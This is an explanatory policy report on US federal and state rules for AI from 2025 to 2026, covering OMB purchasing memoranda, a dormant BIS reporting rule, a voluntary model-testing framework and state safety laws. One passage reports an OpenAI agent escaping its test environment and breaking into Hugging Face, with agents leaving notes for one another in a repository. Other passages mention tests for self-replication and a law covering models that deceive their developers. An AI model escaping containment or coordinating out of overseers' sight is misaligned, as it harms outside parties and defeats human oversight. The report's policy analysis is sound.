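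Comparing inventories from before and after April 2025 is also difficult. If an agency lists fewer risky uses, it may have retired some systems, or the narrower presumptions may no longer cover them. If it lists more, it could be using more AI or classifying its systems more carefully. The Defense Department does not have to list its uses individually. M-24-10 required it to publish totals instead, including how many uses affected rights or safety, but M-25-21 does not require those totals.

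### The December 2025 memorandum on unbiased AI

On 11 December 2025 Vought issued another purchasing memorandum, M-26-04, to carry out Trump's order on ideological bias in the government's AI. The memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a large language model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

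Agencies must put these principles into every new request to buy a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. They must ask vendors for at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for the hidden instructions that guide the model, the results of tests on political topics, or details of changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, but they should avoid demanding the model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

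M-26-04 supplements the April memoranda and applies to different systems. An agency that buys a chatbot to help staff draft emails must include the neutrality terms, even if the chatbot is not high-impact. The fraud software in the earlier example would be high-impact, but the neutrality terms would not normally apply to it if it were not generative AI.

M-26-04 brought back some of the paperwork that OMB had dropped in April, but for a different purpose. M-24-18 had required vendors of general-purpose generative AI to explain how they tested their models and limited harmful output. Under M-26-04, an agency checking a model against the two principles may ask how the vendor uses red-teaming to guard against biased answers and what kinds of output its safety filters restrict. OMB did not restore the requirement to look for unequal results between demographic groups. A model that works less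 well for some people violates the neutrality principle only if its developer intentionally built in an ideological judgment.

Under OMB memorandum M-26-04, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) implemented the memorandum through an acquisition letter in May, although the department may have changed other policies earlier. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

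### Continuity or weaker protection

The White House said the April memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration" in a fact sheet that the Benton Institute reposted as *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*. In the announcement by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

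Outside observers saw more continuity. Brookings published *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told IAPP that the new memoranda were "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place". He said agencies should not throw out their earlier work. The texts support him on how agencies manage AI, since they kept the officials, boards, inventories, waivers, duty to stop unsafe uses and most of the testing.

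There is also a strong case, based on the same texts, that the memoranda weakened people's rights. The two practices that Vought dropped completely, notice of adverse decisions and opting out, had applied only to rights-impacting AI. M-24-10 also counted outputs with "a discriminatory effect" among the sources of risk, whereas M-25-21 refers to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The older wording more clearly covers disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. M-24-10 also required agencies to reduce disparities that were lawful but made government less equitable, and M-25-21 does not.

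The rules for checking whether agencies' AI works therefore stayed largely the same, but the rules on what agencies must tell the people it affects, and what they must find out about unequal treatment, changed more. Part of the continuity came from Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, and Vought cited the act when he told agencies to protect civil rights and reduce unlawful discrimination.

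## The proposed rule requiring reports on the largest AI models

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have applied to private companies, unlike OMB's memoranda, which applied to federal agencies. Companies that trained the largest AI models or owned the largest computing clusters would have had to notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions about security and testing. BIS never finalized the rule, but it does not appear to have formally withdrawn it either.

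### What would have triggered a report

BIS planned to add one section to its existing regulations on industrial surveys. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to notify BIS if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- carrying out a training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations
- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second

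BIS took the threshold for training runs from Biden's 2023 order but changed the definition of a cluster. The order had counted only machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. BIS proposed a higher speed, which would have excluded some clusters with slower links. It also dropped the single-site condition, making it harder for a company to avoid reporting by spreading its machines across neighboring buildings.

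The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including universities. But BIS estimated that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the training threshold. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, though the commerce secretary could have slowed that growth by raising the thresholds.

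BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a model after the main stage of training, but it did not explain whether a company should add together the operations from each stage when applying the training threshold. If a developer used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for the main stage and 0.4 × 10²⁶ for later stages, only the total would exceed the threshold.

### How large the thresholds were

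A cluster exactly at the threshold can perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives as 100 exaflops. At that rate, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Large training runs do not sustain the theoretical peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak, the cluster would need about 29 days.

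The number of chips in such a cluster depends on the chip model and the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster at lower precision. The table uses approximate peak speeds for the server versions of three Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Precision | Peak operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 16-bit | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | About 320,000 |
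| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | About 101,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | About 51,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | About 44,000 |

These speeds exclude sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation, because BIS told companies to leave it out. Manufacturers often advertise speeds with sparsity, which are twice as high for these chips. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, as is usual in the industry.

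BIS did not specify a precision, however. It referred only to a cluster's theoretical maximum "for AI training", which developers can do at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would be below the threshold at 16 bits and above it at 8 bits. BIS would have needed to specify the precision in a final rule or in the instructions it planned to send companies.

A company could also cross the training threshold without owning a reportable cluster. A run on 25,000 H100s, at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 117 days. Conversely, a cloud company that owned 150,000 H100s would have had to report them even if it only rented them out.

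### From the first notice to the last

On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, a company would email BIS a notice listing the covered activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. BIS could keep returning it, with another 14 days each time, until it was complete. If BIS only wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days but could ask for more time.

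Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a company planned one large training run for that September. It would have reported the run in April, when notices covered plans up to 15 October, and again in July. BIS's explanation of the rule suggests the company would also have reported it in October, as an activity of the quarter that had just ended. If it had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this on each of the next seven quarterly dates, from January 2026 to July 2027. After that, it could have stopped reporting until it planned another run or cluster.

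Because the six-month periods overlapped, BIS would have learned of most large runs before they began. But BIS could not have used the rule to stop or delay a run. A company that had sent its notice could have started training while still answering BIS's questions.

### What companies would have disclosed

BIS's questions had to cover the training plans, ownership of model weights, security measures and red-team results that section 4.2 already required companies to report. They also had to cover how a company had responded to the red-team tests, and other information about its models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security.

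BIS wanted red-team results showing whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through software tools, copy and spread itself, or help people outside governments develop biological weapons.

BIS could also ask about topics not on this list, so companies could not tell from the proposed text how much they would have to disclose. That is a reasonable objection to a duty with a 30-day deadline. The list also left out the location and total computing power of each cluster, which Biden's order had specifically required cluster owners to report. BIS presumably meant to ask about them anyway.

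A company would have had to notify BIS of any AI training run above 10²⁶ operations, whatever the model was for. But most of the questions concerned dual-use foundation models, a category limited to risky general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. A company training a very large weather model might therefore have had to give notice even though most of the questions did not apply to its model.

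The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing information it collects this way unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. Anyone who willfully fails to provide required information can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Representative Timmons had asked about the possibility of prison at the March 2024 hearing.

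### The reports BIS collected without a rule

BIS began collecting this information almost eight months before it proposed the rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Neil Chilson told Congress he had heard that requests went out in mid-December 2023, so BIS may have made earlier inquiries, or he may have had the date wrong.

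BIS could do this because the Defense Production Act lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It treated AI as another industry to survey under the act. In its press release for the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS called the January exercise a "pilot survey". The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many companies replied or how much they disclosed.

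The proposed rule would have changed this arrangement in three main ways. Companies would have had to report without being asked, whereas in January BIS had to identify which companies to ask. They would have had to update their information every quarter. The duty to report would also have extended to owners of large clusters who did not develop models. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only what had changed since.

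BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. BIS did not explain its estimate, and a company that had to collect records from its security, research and legal teams could easily have spent more. Even so, the cost would have been small for a company able to buy 100,000 advanced chips.

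### Comments on the proposal

BIS gave the public 30 days to comment, until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular whether notices should be quarterly, how it should collect and store the information, and whether the thresholds were suitable.

In its comment, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended a voluntary channel through which companies' employees and third parties could also report to BIS. It saw roles for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies. This would have addressed a weakness in the proposal, because BIS would otherwise have depended on what each company chose to test and how candidly it described the results. The proposed rule gave employees no channel for telling BIS if they thought their company had left out an alarming test.

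Critics of section 4.2 had made the main arguments against compulsory reports before the comment period opened. They said that the Defense Production Act did not authorize the reports and that a government collection of AI companies' secrets would attract foreign hackers. BIS took the hacking concern seriously enough to call the information "extremely sensitive" and ask for advice on storing it. But it proposed that companies send their first notices, which would list planned training runs and clusters, to an ordinary departmental email address. Companies would have sent more detailed answers later, in whatever form BIS prescribed.

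### Whether the Defense Production Act is enough

Trump's revocation left in place two of the rule's three legal authorities, the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603. President Obama used that order in 2012 to delegate powers under the act to the Commerce Department and other departments.

Those two are probably enough for another survey like the ones BIS already conducts. As long as Congress keeps section 705 of the act in force, the department could send AI developers new questions without a new regulation.

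A permanent reporting rule would be harder to justify without the 2023 order. BIS wrote that it was using its powers under the act "to carry out its obligations" under section 4.2, which required much of the information companies would have to report. Those obligations no longer exist. If BIS deleted the reference to the revoked order and issued the rule as final, a company could argue in court that the public had commented on a rule with a different justification. Publishing a new proposal would be safer.

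BIS did give reasons that do not depend on Biden's order. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know four things:

- how many American companies could develop such models, and whether it should encourage more development
- whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone
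- whether they were secure against attack
- how adversaries might use such models against the United States

The first of these reasons answers part of Chilson's objection that American companies had no difficulty supplying AI, because the government may need to study the industry to find out whether there is a shortage. The reasons about reliability and security are also fairly strong for models the military might buy.

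BIS's fourth reason was weaker. Test results on biological weapons reveal a danger to the public but little about whether American industry can supply the armed forces. BIS argued that the results would help it judge whether the defense industry needed investment to counter such dangers. It could also note that the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. A court might accept these arguments, particularly from a president who claimed an urgent threat. Still, a rule limited to computing clusters, training plans and the security of model weights would be easier to defend than one with open-ended questions about safety.

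Trump's instructions are a larger obstacle for now. A new duty on AI developers would be hard to reconcile with Executive Order 14179. Since January 2025 he has also required agencies to offset new regulations under a "one-in, ten-out" policy. He or a later president could change these instructions without Congress.

### What happened to the proposal

The Trump administration kept the rule on its list of planned regulations, the Unified Agenda, for more than seven months after revoking the order behind it. The edition published on 4 September 2025 placed the rule in the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*.

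The rule's listing in the final rule stage does not mean that the administration intended to adopt it. In *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025), the Congressional Research Service explains that this stage also includes "other final actions" and that a listing does not commit an agency to finishing anything. BIS's plan to rescind Biden's restrictions on AI chip exports was listed in the same stage.

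Two other BIS rules on that list were later withdrawn, even though they were at the final rule stage in September 2025. One was on ending certain trade investigations and the other was on an export license exception. Both were among the withdrawn rules when the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the next edition in 2026. The AI reporting rule may therefore have stayed on the 2025 list simply because no one had removed it.

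The next edition came out in mid-July 2026 (Kreinik, 2026, *Commerce Department Publishes Rulemaking Docket*). It covers rules that the department expected to work on from November 2025 to October 2026 (Department of Commerce, 2026, *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary does not list the AI reporting rule among the planned, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. But the firm was summarizing international trade rules, and this rule concerned American companies' domestic activities, so its absence is weak evidence of what BIS decided.

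Better evidence that BIS was not about to issue the rule comes from the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews significant regulatory actions before agencies issue them. BIS had classed the proposal as one. The office's list for 19 July 2026, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), has four BIS rules, on Sudan, critical technologies, drones and space, but not the AI reporting rule (identifier 0694-AJ55).

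As of December 2026, the Federal Register appears to contain neither a final rule nor a notice withdrawing the proposal. An online tracker of Federal Register documents still lists the U.S. Department of Commerce document as a proposed rule, with no matching final rule. "Dormant" is therefore a more accurate description of the proposal than "withdrawn".

The distinction does not affect companies' present duties, but it could matter if a later administration wanted to revive the proposal. That administration could start from BIS's text and the 2024 comments, although the proposal is now more than two years old and rests partly on a revoked order. If the rule is no longer on the latest Unified Agenda, Trump's regulatory policy also requires BIS to get written approval from the OMB director before issuing it, unless a law requires the rule.

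### The separate proposal on foreign cloud customers

BIS had published another proposal on 29 January 2024, three days after it sent out the survey. It would have required American companies that rent out computing power over the internet to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also included duties specific to AI.

The two proposals had different legal bases. The cloud proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the national emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump has kept in force. BIS published it as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a title taken from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. That order directed the Commerce Department to propose the identity checks.

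The department asked for early comments in September 2021 but did not follow up with a rule, according to Mayer Brown (2024). Biden's 2023 order added the requirements on foreign resellers and on foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a cloud company would have had to report such training once it knew of it. It would also have had 30 days to drop a foreign reseller that it knew, or should have known, had failed to fix problems. BIS left the technical definition of a reportable model for the commerce secretary to publish later. Until then, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned, the wording could have covered every sufficiently large AI model, because almost any very capable model might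 help a hacker.

Trump's revocation of the 2023 order therefore affected only part of the cloud proposal. The instruction to check foreign customers' identities remains in his own 2021 order, but the revocation removed the presidential instructions behind the provisions on resellers and AI training. The department would probably need a new order to finish those provisions, because the 1977 act gives emergency powers to the president, and the department can use them only if he delegates them.

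BIS does not appear to have finalized any part of this proposal. The September 2025 agenda included a planned rule on cloud computing, but that was a separate measure about the security of technology supply chains.

In November 2026 BIS restricted some foreign customers' access to American computing power through a separate interim final rule, which took effect before the agency had considered public comments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Since 19 November, advanced chips have required an export license if they are for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters,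 whereas the 2024 proposal would have required a cloud company to report even a German or Japanese customer that was training a model that could help with cyberattacks.

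## What took the place of mandatory reports from frontier developers

Since Trump revoked the 2023 order, no federal rule has required companies to report on the most powerful AI models they are building. In June 2026 he set up a voluntary scheme to give federal officials early access to some of these models. Ten days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's use of export controls forced two new models offline. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some reports, mostly to state officials.

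### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about protecting computer networks. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their defenses and form a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that new models such as Anthropic's Mythos had exposed alarming weaknesses in software.

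Under Section 3, officials had 60 days to create a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models qualify.

Biden's order initially used computing power as its threshold, so a company could work out before training a model whether it would have to report. Under Trump's order, officials need a working model to test, and a company may not know how close its model is to a classified threshold. However, testing abilities is a more direct way to find dangerous models. It could identify a small model that is very good at hacking and would exclude a huge weather model.

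The new definition covers only cyber abilities, while Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model also covered the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A model that had that ability but was poor at hacking would not meet the new definition.

Section 3(b) required officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer could use it to ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. Early access is meant to let organizations responsible for critical infrastructure use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses before hackers get something similar.

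The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to these other partners. The order's wording therefore allows access more than 30 days before public release, though many accounts, including one by Defense One (2026), describe the limit as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could start testing it on 1 September.

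Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part.

Officials could learn more by testing a model themselves than by reading a company's account of its own tests, as they did under section 4.2 of the 2023 order. But they would learn it later, and only if the company agreed. Trump's order does not call for companies to disclose their training plans or how they protect their model weights from theft. Under the 2023 order, the government could have learned about a model from its training plans before the model existed.

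### The version Trump did not sign

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes his change of mind to reported calls from David Sacks and technology executives. According to Axios, Trump said the broader version could have hurt American competitiveness.

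The clearest change from an earlier outline was to the testing period. Defense One reported that the outline had asked companies for 90 days of access before public release. The Washington Times (2026) presented the clause against licensing as another difference.

Accounts disagree about how much else changed. Axios described the cancelled version as stricter, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, also thought it was much the same as the earlier drafts. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he called the signed order "a minor win for the tech industry" and added that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

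On paper, section 3(c) resolves Sacks's objection that voluntary tests would amount to licensing. He also worried that a later administration might make the tests compulsory, and section 3(c) cannot prevent that. A later president could revoke Executive Order 14409 and try to base compulsory tests on a statute such as the Defense Production Act.

### How BIS forced two Anthropic models offline

Soon after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards for general use. On 12 June, BIS placed export controls on both models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to disable them for all customers worldwide, according to Coleman (2026) in the policy newsletter *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. BIS reportedly acted after Amazon told officials how a user could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

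Under BIS's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic probably could not check the nationality of all its users quickly, so shutting the models down for everyone was the safest way to comply.

Anthropic then negotiated with the government, and by the end of June it had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on safety procedures, and make Fable 5's filters block more requests related to hacking. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after BIS acted. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using its models to secure software.

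BIS could do this without Executive Order 14409. Its power over exports normally comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact. Section 3(c) limits only how officials may read section 3, so it did not prevent BIS from using another law to keep a model off the market. Still, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the shutdown "cut against the administration’s own stated approach" and warns that the government can now suspend a company's main product with little notice, using undisclosed criteria.

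If the reports about Amazon are right, officials learned about the problem from another company after Fable 5 was on sale. The 2023 reporting duty might not have helped, because Anthropic could not have reported a weakness its own tests had missed.

OpenAI's next models also reached the public more slowly, though no export control was involved. The company confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organizations vetted by the government. It acted under pressure from the administration, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. OpenAI objected to this kind of government access becoming "the long-term default". It released the models publicly on 9 July, more than three weeks before the voluntary framework was due.

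### The framework the White House kept private

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August they discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. The White House decided not to publish it, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The order had provided for classified tests but did not say that the framework itself should be secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished.

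Outsiders know about the framework mostly through people familiar with it. It reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

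Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will then examine it for up to 30 days. During that time the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it. The framework may also limit access by the company's own employees, which would matter because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and such use can be risky.

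Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers would face less government scrutiny, but some smaller companies worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry officials in Washington most. A voluntary American testing scheme would have had little influence over their developers anyway, and the government can test those models once they are public.

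The framework's timing leaves a larger gap. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under cybersecurity testing escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own system. OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

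A review that starts when a model is almost ready to launch would probably come too late to catch such behavior in early testing. Officials might have known more about the model under the 2023 reporting duty. But section 4.2 did not specifically require companies to report accidents, so officials might not have learned of the escape any sooner.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, objected that the framework cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wanted a civilian agency in charge. Under the 2026 order, the NSA makes the main decision, and officials need only consult the Commerce Department, which had received the 2023 reports, on the tests and the framework.

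### The "super intelligence" order and the industry accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He and six technology executives also signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law. Press accounts of the order mention no duty on companies.

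The accord is the document that contains requests to companies. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and one page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft had attended the August meeting but did not sign.

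Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should make sure their models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
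- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

Unlike the June framework, the accord covers training as well as release, and dangers other than hacking. But the reports go to each company's board, so the accord does little to restore the reporting that the government lost in January 2025. It is also not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord says its measures might eventually become law.

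Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

### Whether Trump continued or reversed his 2025 policy

The administration presents its 2026 orders as a continuation of its earlier AI policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes June's Executive Order 14409 as part of a series of actions that began when Trump ended Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reported that officials also contrasted Biden's top-down approach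 with working "hand-in-hand with American industry".

The texts mostly support the administration. Executive Order 14179 did not ban testing, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government work with developers to evaluate frontier models for security risks. The June order and the September accord are voluntary.

Critics on the left and right see a reversal. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors new technology, argued in June 2026 that the order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had attacked Biden's order at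 the March 2024 hearing, told Fortune that Trump's plan could turn out "far more arbitrary and burdensome".

These critics have a strong case about June and July 2026. Biden's reporting requirement did not let officials block a model's release, while Trump's BIS took one off the market. OpenAI also had good reason to cooperate after seeing what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Trump kept his 2025 policy of avoiding formal rules, but his administration intervened in particular releases more forcefully than Biden's order provided for. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made up of decisions about individual companies without clear rules.

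It is less clear that the framework itself has become a licensing system. The export controls and the limited release of GPT-5.6 came before officials had finished the framework, so they are better evidence of how the government behaved without it than with it.

### State laws and Trump's order against them

Companies' main legal duties to report on frontier models now come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are the closest replacement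 for the quarterly reports that BIS had proposed, though they cover much less.

Developers must tell the same office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An incident like the Hugging Face breach might not qualify. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to.

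New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for these developers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

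Trump had tried to discourage such laws in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which led to the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, including any that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. But he left open the possibility of federal reporting rules by telling the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

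An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That requires Congress, a court, or a federal regulation that Congress has authorized. The order did not stop New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, or Illinois, which enacted its law in July 2026.

Some companies would rather have one federal law. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing provisions from recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Such a law could restore a national reporting duty that a later president could not revoke by executive order.

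The table compares the 2023 reporting duty with the federal framework and the state laws.

| | 2023 reporting duty | 2026 federal framework | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing, or intending to develop, a dual-use foundation model, initially above 10²⁶ operations; owning a very large computing cluster | The NSA designates a model on the basis of classified cyber tests, and its developer chooses to take part | In California and New York, training a model above 10²⁶ operations; many duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
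| Timing | Ongoing; quarterly under the proposed BIS rule | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Content | Training plans, ownership and security of model weights, red-team results, details of clusters | Access to the model itself | Safety frameworks and serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use in California; independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
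| Recipient | The Commerce Department, in confidence | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | The public for safety frameworks; state officials for incident reports |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for willful failure to report | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |

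## Withdrawn guidance on discrimination and workers

Under Biden, several agencies published guidance on how existing law applies when software helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The Trump administration withdrew or took down most of it between January and September 2025. The revocation of the 2023 order was only part of the reason. Agencies had issued six of the eleven main documents before Biden signed the order or without any instruction in it, and officials justified several withdrawals as part of deregulation in general. The laws against discrimination stayed in force, and private lawsuits over AI have continued.

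### The orders on affirmative action and disparate impact

On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked the AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14173. It revoked Executive Order 11246 and told the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which had enforced that order, to stop requiring affirmative action, according to the law firm Peckar & Abramson. Since 1965, Executive Order 11246 had prohibited federal contractors from discriminating and required them to make positive efforts to recruit and promote women and minorities.

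On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the federal government's use of disparate impact as far as the law allows. Disparate impact matters a great deal for AI because developers rarely intend to exclude anyone. If a résumé filter trained on past hires gives women lower scores, the women will usually have no evidence of intent and must rely on the unequal results.

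In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also covers it. Trump could therefore change which cases federal agencies bring, but not which claims people can make in court.

### What each agency did

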